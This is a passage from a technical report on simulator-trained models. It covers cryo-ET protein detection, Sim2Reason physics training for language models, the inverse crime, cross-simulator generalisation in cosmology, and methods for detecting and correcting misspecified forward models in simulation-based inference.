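Both models had help in this classification test. The researchers supplied the true position of every protein, then labelled each one by a vote among its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space, which were other real proteins with human labels. The average score of 0.90 therefore shows that the network places proteins of the same type close together, but not that it can find and name them unaided. Scores ranged from 0.99 for ribosomes to 0.76 for the enzyme β-galactosidase.

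A second test, on three of the tomograms, also required the models to find the proteins. The researchers gave them five labelled examples of each type as templates and repeated this with 30 random choices of templates. They scored the results with F4, which gives recall 16 times as much weight as precision. CARNIVAL scored between 0.55 and 0.81, and TomoTwin between 0.40 and 0.68. CARNIVAL also scored higher on the denoised versions of all three tomograms, though TomoTwin scored higher on ribosomes in two of the three ordinary ones. Both models' scores are optimistic because they use the detection threshold that worked best, which can be chosen only by someone who already has the answers.

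These tests show that a model trained on data from a simulator with openly unrealistic biology can work on real tomograms. They also suggest that using more of the forward model in training probably helps, but CARNIVAL differs from TomoTwin in several ways at once, and the researchers have not yet removed the settings one at a time to see which matter. Since both models learned from simulations, neither test shows how much accuracy is lost by not training on real labels.

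Toader and colleagues also warn about a problem with every method of this kind. Widening a setting's range protects against a bad guess about its real value, but it doesn't help if real tomograms vary in some way for which the simulator has no setting, and nothing would reveal the omission. The settings also aren't equally trustworthy. The missing wedge follows exactly from the geometry of the tilts, but the formulas for radiation damage and noise are approximations, which the researchers chose partly because they run fast. A poor approximation could teach the network to discard detail that real images still contain.

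### Physics questions from a simulator

The other study, *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, trains language models with a method called Sim2Reason. Its program builds mechanical scenes in three layers. Bodies, such as blocks and spheres, have parameters such as mass and radius. Entities are groups of bodies joined in physically sensible ways, so a block can rest on a prism but not the reverse. A scene joins several randomly chosen entities. The program varies only properties that affect the motion, such as the mass of a hanging block, and not those that usually don't, such as the length of the string.

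A physics engine called MuJoCo then computes the motion, while the program records quantities such as acceleration and string tension. Sometimes a block hits a pulley or falls off its plane, and the motion becomes unpredictable from then on. To catch this, the program slides a window along the record of each body's acceleration and calculates the mean and standard deviation inside it. It cuts the record off where any reading lies at least five standard deviations from the mean. It then picks a body, a quantity and a moment from what remains and writes a question, such as "What is the velocity of block A after three seconds?"

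Many such questions can be answered correctly using the wrong physics. For example, a block and the movable wedge it sits on push on each other, but a model could answer some questions correctly by treating them as one object with their combined mass. Training would then reward the bad physics. The program therefore simulates each scene again with one entity missing or a joint made rigid, and discards the question if any of these simpler scenes gives the same answer. This removes about 15% of questions.

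Training rewards an answer within 5% of the simulator's value. The tolerance allows for numerical error in the simulator, though it also rewards a model that is 4% off because it ignored a small effect. (A later section deals with training against imperfect checkers.) The Qwen2.5 models, an open family in several sizes, saw about 6,400 synthetic questions each and no real physics questions. Qwen3, a stronger and more expensive model, trained for half as many steps. The researchers then tested them all on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad:

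| Model (billions of parameters) | New synthetic questions, before and after | Olympiad mechanics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 4.8% → 12.5% | 5.7% → 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 7.7% → 16.3% | 10.7% → 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 7.0% → 17.0% | 16.1% → 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (32) | 8.9% → 21.9% | 19.8% → 25.2% |
| Qwen3 (30) | 14.8% → 17.4% | 35.6% → 40.0% |

Every model improved on both tests. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the gain on synthetic questions grew with model size, from 7.7 points to 13, but the gain on real Olympiad problems did not, at 7.5 points for the smallest model and 5.4 for the largest. The synthetic figures are rough, since another comparison in the same paper shows the largest Qwen2.5 model rising from 14% to 32%, a gain of 18 points rather than 13.

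The Olympiad figures are rough too. With 77 problems, each is worth 1.3 percentage points, so each model solved only three to six more problems. The improvement across all five models is more convincing than any single gain, and larger tests also showed gains. On 512 mechanics problems from an Indian textbook, all five models gained between 1.8 and 7.6 points. On mechanics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, the largest Qwen2.5 model rose from 34% to 52%.

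Some of what the models learned from the simulator was presumably how to calculate carefully through many steps, rather than physics. When the researchers trained the smallest model on 17,000 mathematics problems instead, its Olympiad score rose from 5.7% to 10.0%, more than half the gain from simulator training. Simulator training also improved the largest Qwen2.5 model's scores on two mathematics tests. The part that only a physics simulator could teach perhaps lets the smallest model solve two or three more Olympiad problems.

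The details of the training mattered as much as the simulator. Without the shortcut filter, the smallest model reached 7.1% on the Olympiad, barely above where it started. When trained on questions that hide a parameter and ask for it, such as the mass of a block whose final velocity is given, it reached 5.8%, which is no real gain. This counts somewhat against the general idea, because those are the questions that require inferring a hidden state from observations. Training the largest Qwen2.5 model to imitate 200,000 worked solutions that stronger models had written for synthetic questions raised its synthetic score by two points but lowered its Olympiad score by almost four.

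Olympiad problems are real in the sense that people wrote them for other people, but they mostly describe an idealised world, and their answer keys rely on the same Newtonian mechanics that MuJoCo computes. The study shows that skill learned from a program's stilted questions can carry over to questions written by examiners, and that this training works about as well as training on real questions. Qwen3 scored 40.0% with simulator training, while a rival model trained on more than 5,000 curated physics problems scored 38.6%. The study does not show whether MuJoCo's blocks and pulleys behave like those in a laboratory.

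### The inverse crime

Researchers can avoid the need for real answers by testing on fresh cases from the simulator that made the training set. Specialists in inverse problems call this the inverse crime. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) defines the term as using the same, or very nearly the same, theoretical ingredients both to produce synthetic data and to invert them. The phrase comes from a standard reference on inverse scattering, which calls for test data from a program with "no connection" to the one that does the inverting.

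The network for the worn factory sensor would pass such a test. It predicts that 94.7% of alarms come from faulty parts, and that is the share in any new simulated batch. The true figure is 88.2%, but the test can't reveal the error because the test data contains the same mistake as the training data.

In imaging the effect can be worse. Hanold, Boffi and colleagues (2026) explain in *AdjointFlow* that physical measurements often suppress fine detail, so a small change in the measurement can correspond to a large change in the object. To recover that detail, an inverse model has to magnify small differences, which also magnifies the simulator's errors. If the same simulator produced the test data, there are no such errors to magnify.

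The test is still useful for checking the program, according to *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a guide to imaging a body's interior from electrical measurements. If a method can't recover an object even from noiseless data simulated with its own model, it has a bug or breaks one of its own assumptions. For a proper evaluation, the guide recommends generating the test data with an independent forward model, or at least on a much finer mesh (the grid on which the program solves its equations) that does not simply subdivide the one used for reconstruction. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020), a paper on working out the shapes of asteroids, says that changing the grid is not enough. The simulation that produces the test data should also use different noise, including some that does not follow a bell curve, and a different rule for how the surface scatters light, with some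 random variation.

Testing a method on data from the same simulator it uses for reconstruction can make it look better than it is, by an amount that depends on how large the simulator's errors are relative to the noise. *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (2026) compares a learned method of reconstructing X-ray scans with a classical one, first on data from the forward model used in the reconstruction and then on data from a grid five times finer. At moderate and high noise, the modelling error was at most about 7% of the noise. The learned method led by roughly two to four decibels (a logarithmic measure of image accuracy), and this lead changed by no more than 0.26 decibels when the data came from one version of the finer grid. At low noise, the comparison did depend on how the data were generated. Same-simulator tests are therefore least informative for instruments that produce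 clean measurements.

*Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) argues that the charge does not apply to a model that learns from examples and never runs the simulator itself. In its experiments, one program generated both the training pairs and the test data, but the reconstruction method used only the pairs. The paper adds that in real applications the training data and the new measurement would come from very similar conditions, perhaps even the same device. This is a fair answer if the training pairs are real measurements, but if they come from a simulator and the new measurement comes from a real instrument, the conditions differ and the model has learned the simulator's assumptions from the examples.

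*Simulation-Based Imaging* (Bodmer and Pitman, 2026) is about using sound to see inside objects. The simulator sends a pulse into a cube from each face in turn, and 144 sensors on the surface record the echoes. The cube contains one to three smaller, denser cubes. The researchers trained a network on 900 of these simulations to produce a three-dimensional map of the density. On 100 more simulations from the same solver, the network reliably located the small cubes. Adding 5% noise to the readings raised the error by 13%. With only 24 of the sensors, the network did almost as well as with all 144.

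Both of those reassuring results depend on the simulator. The noise was of the simplest kind, and the network had trained with it. Bodmer and Pitman attribute the good performance with few sensors to echoes, which bounce off perfectly rigid walls until they have reached every part of the cube from several directions. Real objects don't have such walls, so a real device may need more sensors. They call the absence of real data their central limitation and physical validation the most important next step. They still conclude that such models "can function as viable imaging devices", but a test inside one simulator can't establish that.

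They also cite McKnight and colleagues (2024), whose results suggest how large the gap might be. Models trained on simulated ultrasound scored an F1 of only 0.394 on real measurements, close to chance. After the researchers adapted the training to the real equipment, for example by using more realistic noise, F1 reached 0.843. So the idea was sound, but the researchers needed real measurements of objects whose insides they knew to learn how badly the first attempt worked.

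The same question arises for language models. *SCIDESIGNBENCH* (van Dijk and Vrkic, 2026) contains 520 design tasks in 14 scientific fields. The model proposes a design, such as a drug dose and schedule that would keep the drug's concentration in the blood at a target level, and a simulator scores it. On a subset of ten fields, the best of seven general-purpose models met all the targets in 29% of tasks at the first attempt. After 20 rounds of feedback from the simulator, the best model at that stage met them all in 76%.

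The researchers then trained a much smaller, eight-billion-parameter model, using the simulators' scores as the reward. Its success rate rose from 30% to 41% at modifying drug molecules, from 24% to 36% at designing doses, and from 42% to 59% at adapting molecules to fit a protein. The researchers kept the training goals separate from the test tasks, but they used the same simulators for the training rewards and the test scores.

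Whether this matters varies by field, and van Dijk and Vrkic grade their simulators accordingly. Some are exact. A digital filter's frequency response can be calculated mathematically, so a filter that passes in the simulator needs no further test. Others solve a simplified scientific model or use formulas fitted to data. None of the three training experiments used an exact simulator. The dosing task uses simplified equations for how the body absorbs and clears a drug, the protein task uses a simplified physical model of binding, and the molecule task uses fitted formulas. Van Dijk and Vrkic consider the rewards from simplified models trustworthy and worry mainly about those from fitted formulas. They may be right that the simplified equations are solved correctly, but an exact solution can still be wrong about the real system if the equations leave out something important. A molecule with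 an excellent binding score may fail to bind in a test tube, and no one in the study tested for this.

### Training on one simulator and testing on another

Cosmologists can observe only one universe, so they have only one real test case, even where other measurements have determined its properties. They therefore often train a network on data from one simulator and test it on data from another, which stands in for the real universe.

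Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026), in *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*, did this with a network that estimates two properties of a universe from the positions and motions of its galaxies. One is the density of matter, written Ωm, and the other is how strongly matter clumps together, written σ8. The network had learned from simulations made with a galaxy model called IllustrisTNG. The researchers applied it, unchanged, to 201 simulated universes from CROCODILE, which represents the effects of exploding stars and black holes differently. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error:

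| Test universes | Error in Ωm | Error in σ8 |
|---|---|---|
| IllustrisTNG, as in training | 0.035 | 0.093 |
| CROCODILE, all 201 | 0.132 | 0.124 |
| CROCODILE, the 155 with no more galaxies than any in training | 0.053 | 0.107 |

Over all 201 universes, the network did no better than guessing the average value every time. For Ωm, the worst errors came almost entirely from the 46 universes with more galaxies than any in the training data. Without those universes, the error was only one and a half times the original. Some of the difference in galaxy numbers has nothing to do with cosmology. The CROCODILE program turns gas into "star particles", and the number it makes from each gas particle is a computational choice. Raising that number from one to four increased the number of galaxies in an otherwise identical universe from 5,100 to 9,200.

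The network's stated uncertainties were worse than its estimates. If the uncertainties were right, the squared error divided by the squared uncertainty would average about 1. Even without the few most extreme cases, it averaged 30 for Ωm and 25 for σ8, so the errors were roughly five times as large as the stated uncertainties. Leaving out the universes with too many galaxies lowered the average to 4.6 for Ωm, but only to 22 for σ8. Anyone can check a galaxy count without knowing the answer, and the next section covers such warning signs, but there was no similarly obvious sign of the σ8 error.

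An obvious remedy is to train on several simulators, in the hope that their quirks cancel out. *Mitigating Simulator Dependence in AI Parameter Inference for the Epoch of Reionization* (Solt, Pober and Bach, 2026) tested this with four simulators of the period when the first galaxies ionised the hydrogen around them. The paper's network estimates how long that process took. The total amount of training data was always the same, so a network trained on three simulators got a third as much data from each as a network trained on only one.

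| Simulators in training | Mean squared error on those simulators | Mean squared error on unseen ones |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Two | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Three | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Training on three simulators instead of one cut the error on unseen simulators by about 60%, but that error was still more than four times the error on familiar ones. Variety may also explain less of the improvement than it seems to. Three of the four simulators are versions of one program, and two of those are so alike that a network trained on either does well on the other. When one of these two is held out for testing, a network trained on just one of the remaining simulators has a one-in-three chance of having trained on its close match, while a network trained on all three is certain to have done so. The average error would therefore fall even if the other two simulators didn't help.

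The individual results partly fit this suspicion. A network trained on A alone had an error of 0.02 on B, and adding the other two simulators to the training set raised it to 0.06. But variety did help in some cases where the training set had no very similar simulator. For instance, training on both B and the most different simulator, rather than on B alone, reduced the error on another version of the program from 0.28 to 0.20. Training on more of the other simulators did not clearly improve results on the most different one. With only four simulators, it is hard to separate the effect of variety from that of including a similar simulator.

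Some tests of training on more than one simulator give only limited evidence that it helps on real data. *Simulation-based inference from the Lyman-alpha forest 1D power spectrum with CAMELS* (2026) reports that a network trained on simulations from one of two galaxy models had trouble with simulations from the other. A network trained on both recovered the cosmological quantities correctly in tests on new simulations from those same two models. This shows that a network can learn two simulators at once, but not how well it would do on a third or on real observations.

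If a network trained on one simulator fails on a second, that is strong evidence that it has learned something specific to the first. Success on the second is weaker evidence that the network will work on real data, because simulators share assumptions. Nagamine and colleagues point out that several established galaxy models describe galactic winds in structurally similar ways, and that their developers tuned them to match much the same observations. If these models are all wrong in the same way, a network trained on one could work well on the others and still give wrong answers about the real universe.

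### Varying the simulator at random

Training on several simulators resembles domain randomisation, an older idea from robotics, where people often train a controller in simulation and then install it in a physical machine. Toader and colleagues credit the idea to a 2017 paper by Tobin and colleagues. The method varies the simulator's parameters at random over a wide range, so that the real world falls somewhere within it, instead of trying to match the real world exactly. Outside robotics, Billot and colleagues (2023) applied the method to brain scans. Harastani and colleagues (2025) applied it to the same kind of tomograms as CARNIVAL, and made an existing protein-finding program more accurate by retraining it on randomised simulations.

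CARNIVAL's ranges of microscope settings are a form of domain randomisation. Ordinary domain randomisation trains a network on many different scenes under many different conditions, and the network has to learn which differences matter. CARNIVAL instead trains on the same scene under two sets of conditions, with a loss that directly teaches the network to ignore the differences between them. Both methods help only with differences the simulator can produce. Solt and colleagues' network trained on three simulators and still had difficulty with a fourth, because the fourth's rules for how gas becomes ionised were not a mixture of the other three's.

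### Cases that nobody can check

All the successes on real data come from cases where people had answers. Toader and colleagues were motivated by the fact that human annotations leave out small, rare proteins. Yet they tested their model on five types that people had annotated, and the proteins it learned to recognise were all large (above 100 kilodaltons). They dropped a sixth type because the competition's organisers had little confidence in its annotations. This was reasonable, since a score against unreliable labels would have meant little, but it also removed the only type with poor human labels, where a model trained on simulations would be most useful.

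There is some reason to expect the skill to extend to rare proteins. A microscope degrades rare and common proteins by the same physical process, so what the network learned about the missing wedge and the noise should still apply. But a smaller protein gives a weaker signal, and an approximation in the simulation that does no harm to a ribosome might hide the smaller protein completely. Testing this would require real tomograms containing small proteins in known positions, which the field lacks.

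## How does a wrong forward model show itself when there are no true answers?

A wrong forward model can be detected when real observations look different from anything it would produce. But if different hidden states could equally well explain the effect of its errors, the observations look normal even though the answers are wrong.

Suppose an instrument is meant to report *z* but reports 1.2*z*. The developers don't know how large *z* usually is, so they train the inverse model on values spread evenly from 0 to 200, and it learns to return the reading as its estimate. For most real objects *z* lies between 40 and 60, so most readings lie between 48 and 72, well inside the training range. An object with *z* = 50 gives a reading of 60 and an estimate of 60. Every estimate is 20% too high, and more readings would not expose the error, because a perfect instrument would give the same readings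 if every object's *z* were 20% larger. In the terms used earlier, the readings don't identify the instrument's scale.

Outside knowledge can expose a wrong forward model. If the developers knew that *z* averages 50, they could infer from an average reading of 60 that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was the instrument or an unusual batch of objects. They could find out which by measuring a single reference object known to have *z* = 50.

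Other errors show up in the observations themselves. Suppose the instrument records a curve instead of a single number, and a loose cable adds a spike to it. If no value of *z* produces a spike in the simulator, one such curve is enough reason to suspect that the simulator is wrong.

Statisticians usually call a model misspecified only if no hidden state could make it reproduce the real data. By that definition, the model of the instrument that reports 1.2*z* is not misspecified, because it can reproduce a reading of 60 with *z* = 60. In *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2025) object that such a match may mean little when *z* is a physical quantity people want to know. This report uses their definition, which counts any unacceptably large mismatch in the simulator, the noise or the prior as misspecification.

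### Comparing real observations with simulated ones

The most direct test compares real observations with simulated ones. In the cosmology example, counting galaxies was enough to catch some of the failures. Images and time series have too many features for anyone to check by hand, so *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) compares real and simulated data using features that the network has learned.

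In their system, a summary network compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, and a second network turns the list into a posterior. An extra term in the training loss pushes the summaries of simulated observations towards a standard bell curve. After training, the researchers run real observations, without labels, through the summary network and measure how far the resulting summaries lie from the simulated ones. To set a threshold, they repeat the measurement on many fresh simulated batches, and they raise an alarm if the real distance exceeds 95% of the simulated distances.

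One experiment used a psychological model of how people make quick decisions between two options. The researchers replaced 10% of the reaction times with slow responses, as if from mind-wandering, or with fast guesses, and compared the network's posterior with the one that Markov chain Monte Carlo computes for the same assumed model:

| Reaction times | Distance between real and simulated summaries | Distance between the two posteriors |
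|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 10% slow responses | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| 10% slow and fast mixed | 2.33 | 1.90 |
| 10% fast guesses | 2.68 | 2.66 |

The warning grew with the error, which is what a user needs, since only the first distance is cheap to measure in practice.

The test can miss an error if it affects only features of the data that the summaries leave out. In a simpler experiment, the network had to estimate two averages from 100 data points. Two summaries are enough for that, but they don't have to capture how widely the points scatter, and the test did not detect when the scatter was wrong. With four summaries it did, but the network also made larger errors when the scatter was wrong. A network that is more sensitive to a fault may therefore also make larger errors when that fault is present.

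The test is also weak when there are few real observations. Schmitt and colleagues applied it to a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany. When they simulated epidemics without one of the model's stages of infection, the test detected the difference about 63% of the time from a single epidemic and almost always from five. The test found no problem with the real German figures for March and April 2020, and they concluded that the model was well specified for that period. That conclusion is too strong, because there was only one German epidemic to test, and with one epidemic the test misses the absent stage more than a third of the time. It could also miss a silent error, such as a wrong assumption about the share of infections that people report, if a different number of infections would give the same reported figures.

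An alarm doesn't prove that the forward model is wrong. Changing only the prior also set off the test. A large batch of readings from the 1.2*z* instrument would set it off because they cover a much narrower range than the training data, but readings from a perfect instrument would set it off too. A developer who responded by correcting the prior, as described earlier, would stop the alarm but keep the 20% error.

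### Running the estimate forwards again

A posterior predictive check draws hidden states from the network's posterior, runs each one through the forward model and compares the results with the real observation. It would catch the loose cable, because no simulated curve would have the spike. It would miss the error with the 1.2*z* instrument, because a reading of 60 leads to an estimate of 60 and then to a predicted reading of 60, which matches the observation exactly even though the estimate is wrong.

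Schmitt and colleagues add that the check depends on the posterior, which may itself be wrong. Predictions can match the observations closely even when the estimates are poor. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) compares six methods on a simulated epidemic in which some weekend cases were not reported until Monday, a delay missing from the training simulator. The method whose predictions came closest to the observations had the largest error in its estimates (1.13 in standardised units), while the method with the worst predictions had the smallest (0.44). The differences in prediction were small compared with the variation between cases, so the ranking is partly chance, but anyone choosing a method by this check would have chosen the one with the largest error. *Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference under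 Simulator Misspecification* (2026) also notes a lack of methods that turn better predictions into better posteriors.

### Testing the network on simulated cases

Simulation-based calibration applies the calibration check described earlier to fresh simulated cases, so it tests how well the network inverts the simulator. A network that ignores the observation can pass this test.

Remy and colleagues offer a stricter test. For each measurement, they choose a reference point and calculate the share of the network's samples that lie closer to it than the true hidden state does. If the network is right, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1. They repeat this with many rules for choosing the reference point and score each rule separately, so that ranges too wide for some measurements cannot make up for ranges too narrow for others. They prove that, with enough variety in the rules, only the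 correct posterior gets a perfect score.

But the simulator generates the test cases, as in the inverse crime. For the 1.2*z* instrument, every simulated reading equals *z*, so its network passes the strict version as easily as the ordinary one.

### Checking the network against a known formula

Sometimes developers can calculate *p*(*x* | *z*) as well as simulate from it, so they can compare the network's answer with Bayes' rule for the specific observation they care about. *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2022) does this for mergers of two black holes, which detectors record as a faint ripple in space buried in noise. The hidden state *z* is a list of 15 numbers, including the masses, spins, distance and position in the sky. For any candidate *z*, the researchers can compute the expected wave and, by assuming bell-curve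 noise, calculate how probable the recorded data would be.

Their network, DINGO, proposes many candidates *z*ᵢ for one recording. Each receives a weight, the ratio of what Bayes' rule says to what the network said:

*w*ᵢ = *p*(*x* | *z*ᵢ) × *p*(*z*ᵢ) / *q*(*z*ᵢ | *x*)

If the network is exactly right, all the weights are equal. If not, the weights correct its answer, but the corrected answer relies on fewer samples. The effective number of samples is (Σ*w*ᵢ)² / Σ*w*ᵢ², and the sample efficiency is this number divided by the actual number of samples. For example, four samples have an efficiency of 100% if their weights are equal and 25% if one of them has all the weight.

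Dax and colleagues analysed 42 mergers with two models of the wave, using 100,000 samples for each analysis. The median efficiency was 10.9% (about 10,900 effective samples) with one model and 4.4% (about 4,400) with the other. For one event where DINGO's first answer was noticeably inaccurate, weighting reduced its average difference from a standard Markov chain Monte Carlo analysis to 0.0007 nats (a unit of information), down from 0.0090. An analysis with the slower wave model took about ten hours, while standard methods would take months.

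Very low efficiencies often coincided with bad data. One event had efficiencies of 0.1% and 0.4% with the two models. Its recording contained a glitch, and the black holes may have wobbled more strongly than either model can describe. A recording with a glitch but no wave scored about 0.001%, the lowest value that 100,000 samples can give. The researchers also altered random noise until the network gave almost the same answer as for a real event. The altered noise scored 0.006%, while the real event scored 1.48% with the same network.

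The efficiency measures how well the network matches the assumed formula, but that formula may be wrong. For the 1.2*z* instrument, the two match exactly, so the efficiency would be 100%. DINGO's efficiency falls on a glitch because the network never trained on glitches. A better network might compute the assumed posterior correctly for glitches too, and then its efficiency would be high but its answer would still be meaningless. Dax and colleagues call low efficiency a useful heuristic for finding such data, but it can also be a false alarm, for instance when the masses lie near the edge of the training range.

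The method therefore corrects the network's errors but not errors in the assumed physics. Later work still makes the noise assumption. For example, *Comparing next-generation detector configurations for high-redshift gravitational wave sources* (2025) trains DINGO on signals in Gaussian noise with constant statistical properties. If an error in the wave model had the same effect as a slightly larger mass, neither the weights nor the efficiency would reveal it.

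### Why a network can fail worse than Bayes' rule

Kühmichel and colleagues warned that a network's output for an unfamiliar observation may match no posterior of the assumed model. This can happen because the training loss is an average over simulated observations, so it directly constrains the network's answers only for those observations.

Suppose the 1.2*z* instrument measures an object with *z* = 180 and reports 216, but the training prior stopped at 200. Applying Bayes' rule to the assumed model, with a little noise, would give values just below 200. That answer is wrong, but it follows from the assumptions, and anyone who saw values so close to the limit would suspect the prior. The network might instead return 216 or 150, with a wide or narrow range.

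In the reaction-time experiment, for example, the network and Markov chain Monte Carlo nearly agreed on clean data. When fast guesses made up 10% of the data, the distance between them rose more than tenfold, although both used the same wrong model. Schmitt and colleagues also trained a network to infer the style of handwritten digits from 0 to 4. Its error was roughly seven to nine times as large on the digits 5 to 9, but the test easily detected the change because the summaries of those digits lay so far from the training summaries.

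A network doesn't always do worse than older methods. Sadasivan, Cordero and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Network Driven Simulation Based Inference Method for Pole Position Estimation*, estimated the mass and width of an unstable particle from 11 simulated measurements, two of which they had deliberately spoiled. They compared a simulation-trained network with a conventional fit, which minimises the squared distance to the data:

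| Example | Quantity | True value | Network | Conventional fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two spoiled points | Mass | 857 | 861 | 889 |
| Two spoiled points | Width | 119 | 294 | 483 |
| Lopsided noise | Mass | 150 | 149 | 292 |
| Lopsided noise | Width | 150 | 208 | 57 |

The network came closer every time. But in the first example, the training widths ran evenly from 0 to 500, and guessing the middle, 250, would have beaten both methods. The network's stated uncertainty for that width was 6.5, while its error was about 175. It may have done better than the conventional method partly because its training kept its answers near ordinary values. Sadasivan and colleagues explain that their uncertainty covers only the variation between repeated trainings, and they advise trusting it less than the conventional one.

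When the formula for *p*(*x* | *z*) is available, a user can guard against the network's own failures by applying Schmitt and colleagues' test and running a slower method on the cases it flags. The remaining error is in the forward model.

### Repairs that need no labelled cases

Some repairs work without real cases that have known answers, but they require an assumption about how the simulator is wrong. They help only as far as that assumption holds.

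The narrowest assumption is that a few observations are bad and the rest are fine. Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026) adopt it in *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, for cases where many independent observations share one hidden state. They first train a network on simulations to approximate *p*(*x* | *z*), then update the prior with a rule that, unlike Bayes', gives extreme observations less weight. They prove that outliers cannot shift the resulting posterior arbitrarily far, as they can an ordinary one, and say that this is the first such guarantee for a method whose network can be reused on new data. In an illustration with 10% outliers, all on one side, the ordinary posterior was badly wrong about the spread and lopsidedness of a distribution, while theirs stayed centred on the true values. The method also remained reliable with outliers in tests on simulators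 from epidemiology and telecommunications. It does not help with the 1.2*z* instrument, because no reading is an outlier when all of them are 20% too high.

A more general remedy is to trust every observation less. Sun, Nicholls and Lee (2026), in *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation*, replace *p*(*x* | *z*) in Bayes' rule with *p*(*x* | *z*)^β. Setting β to 1 gives the usual posterior, and smaller values move the answer towards the prior. They train one network that takes β as an input, so a user can change β and immediately see how the answer changes. On four standard problems, the network's results were close to those of slower methods that compute the same weakened posterior. This comparison supports the network's accuracy in computing that posterior, but doesn't test whether the posterior describes the world correctly.

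For the 1.2*z* instrument, weakening the evidence widens the range without moving it much. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the prior is nearly flat. A reading of 60 then gives a 95% range of about 58 to 62. Setting β = 0.25 doubles the width of the range, to about 56 to 64, which still excludes the true value of 50. Including 50 would take a β of about 0.04 or less, and nobody would know to choose that without already knowing the size of the error. Bharti and colleagues also object that weakening the evidence discounts good and bad observations equally.

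O'Callaghan and colleagues try to learn the simulator's error from real observations without labels. Their method, RVNP, first trains a network to imitate the simulator. It then models each real observation as a simulated one plus extra noise, and fits the size and shape of that noise together with the inverse model, so that the two explain the real observations as well as possible. Finally, it holds the size and shape of the noise fixed and trains the inverse model again on simulations that include it. The noise is the same for every hidden state in one version and can vary between hidden states in the other, which the researchers recommend.

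The tests of RVNP covered four problems, each with 100,000 simulations and 10,000 unlabelled observations. The "real" observations also came from simulators, but with a flaw or change absent from training. The table gives a calibration score for the recommended version and three alternatives. A score of 0 means the stated ranges contain the truth as often as they should. A negative score means they contain it too rarely, and ranges that never contained it would score about −0.5.

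| Problem and difference from training | Ordinary network | Noise chosen in advance | Summaries forced to match | RVNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells: dead cells missing from the core | −0.44 | 0.00 | −0.44 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic: weekend cases reported late | −0.45 | 0.09 | −0.48 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum: 20% noise instead of 5% | −0.45 | −0.21 | −0.39 | 0.19 |
| Starlight: an unusual group of stars | −0.29 | −0.49 | −0.24 | 0.01 |

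RVNP was the only one of these methods to avoid serious overconfidence on all four problems. That is its main benefit, since its estimates weren't always better. On the pendulum problem, its ranges were too wide and its average error was 0.09, compared with 0.06 for the ordinary network. It also needs more than about 100 real observations.

The rival methods failed when they relied on a wrong assumption about how real observations differ from simulated ones. Adding noise of a form chosen in advance worked on the first two problems but failed on the others, where the difference took another form. Another method forces the summaries of real observations to match those of simulated ones, on the assumption that any difference between them is an error. On the starlight problem, the real stars did differ from the simulated ones, and this method's average error was 2.63, compared with 1.58 for the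 ordinary network.

With the 1.2*z* instrument, RVNP's result would depend on the prior. If the prior is spread evenly from 0 to 200, the simulator can already explain every reading, so the fit adds no noise and the 20% error remains. If the developers know that *z* has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the readings (average 60, standard deviation 12) don't match what the simulator predicts. RVNP's noise cannot shift or rescale the readings, so the best fit adds noise with a standard deviation of 12. A reading of 60 would then give an estimate of about 54, give or take 8. This range includes the true value of 50, although the method would not have found the fault. O'Callaghan and colleagues accept that without information about the true hidden states, every method is limited by its assumptions about the error. They suggest that people who know more about an instrument could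 build that knowledge into the error model, for example by allowing a constant shift.

### Repairs that use a few labelled cases

A few real cases with known answers can expose errors that no number of unlabelled observations would. Suppose reference objects with *z* = 40, 50 and 60 give readings of 48, 60 and 72. If the developers knew that the instrument multiplied *z* by a constant, one object would be enough to calculate the factor of 1.2. The other two help rule out alternatives, such as a constant shift of 10.

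Wehenkel and colleagues' method RoPE does this for complicated observations. *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), which builds on RoPE, describes the steps. For each labelled case, the developers run the simulator on the known *z* to get a simulated observation to pair with the real one. They then adjust the summary network so that it gives the real observation a summary like that of the simulated one. In the example, the adjusted network would treat a real reading of 60 like a simulated reading of 50, and the rest of the simulation-trained network could stay unchanged.

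With few labelled cases this matching is uncertain, so RoPE next takes a batch of new real observations and a batch of fresh simulations, and pairs them by a method called optimal transport, which looks for the pairing with the smallest total distance between summaries. Each real observation can have several simulated partners with different weights. Its posterior is the weighted average of theirs:

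*p*(*z* | *x*real) = ∫ *p*(*z* | *x*sim) × *p*(*x*sim | *x*real) d*x*sim

This formula assumes that once the simulated partner is known, the real observation carries no further information about *z*. Ruhlmann and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if the simulator ignores part of the hidden state. If the real readings depend on an object's weight and temperature but the simulated ones depend only on weight, no weighted average of simulated posteriors can recover the temperature. RoPE also needs a batch of new observations at once, but its successor does not.

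A few hundred labelled cases may not be enough. *MA-SBI* (2026) tested RoPE on a standard artificial problem with 500 labelled cases. The score was a classifier's accuracy at telling the estimated posterior from the true one, so 0.5 is perfect and 1 is the worst. RoPE scored about 0.9 when pairing 12 new observations at a time and about 0.86 with 200. The paper proposes a rival method, and it used a version of RoPE rebuilt from the published description because no code was public, so the original might do better.

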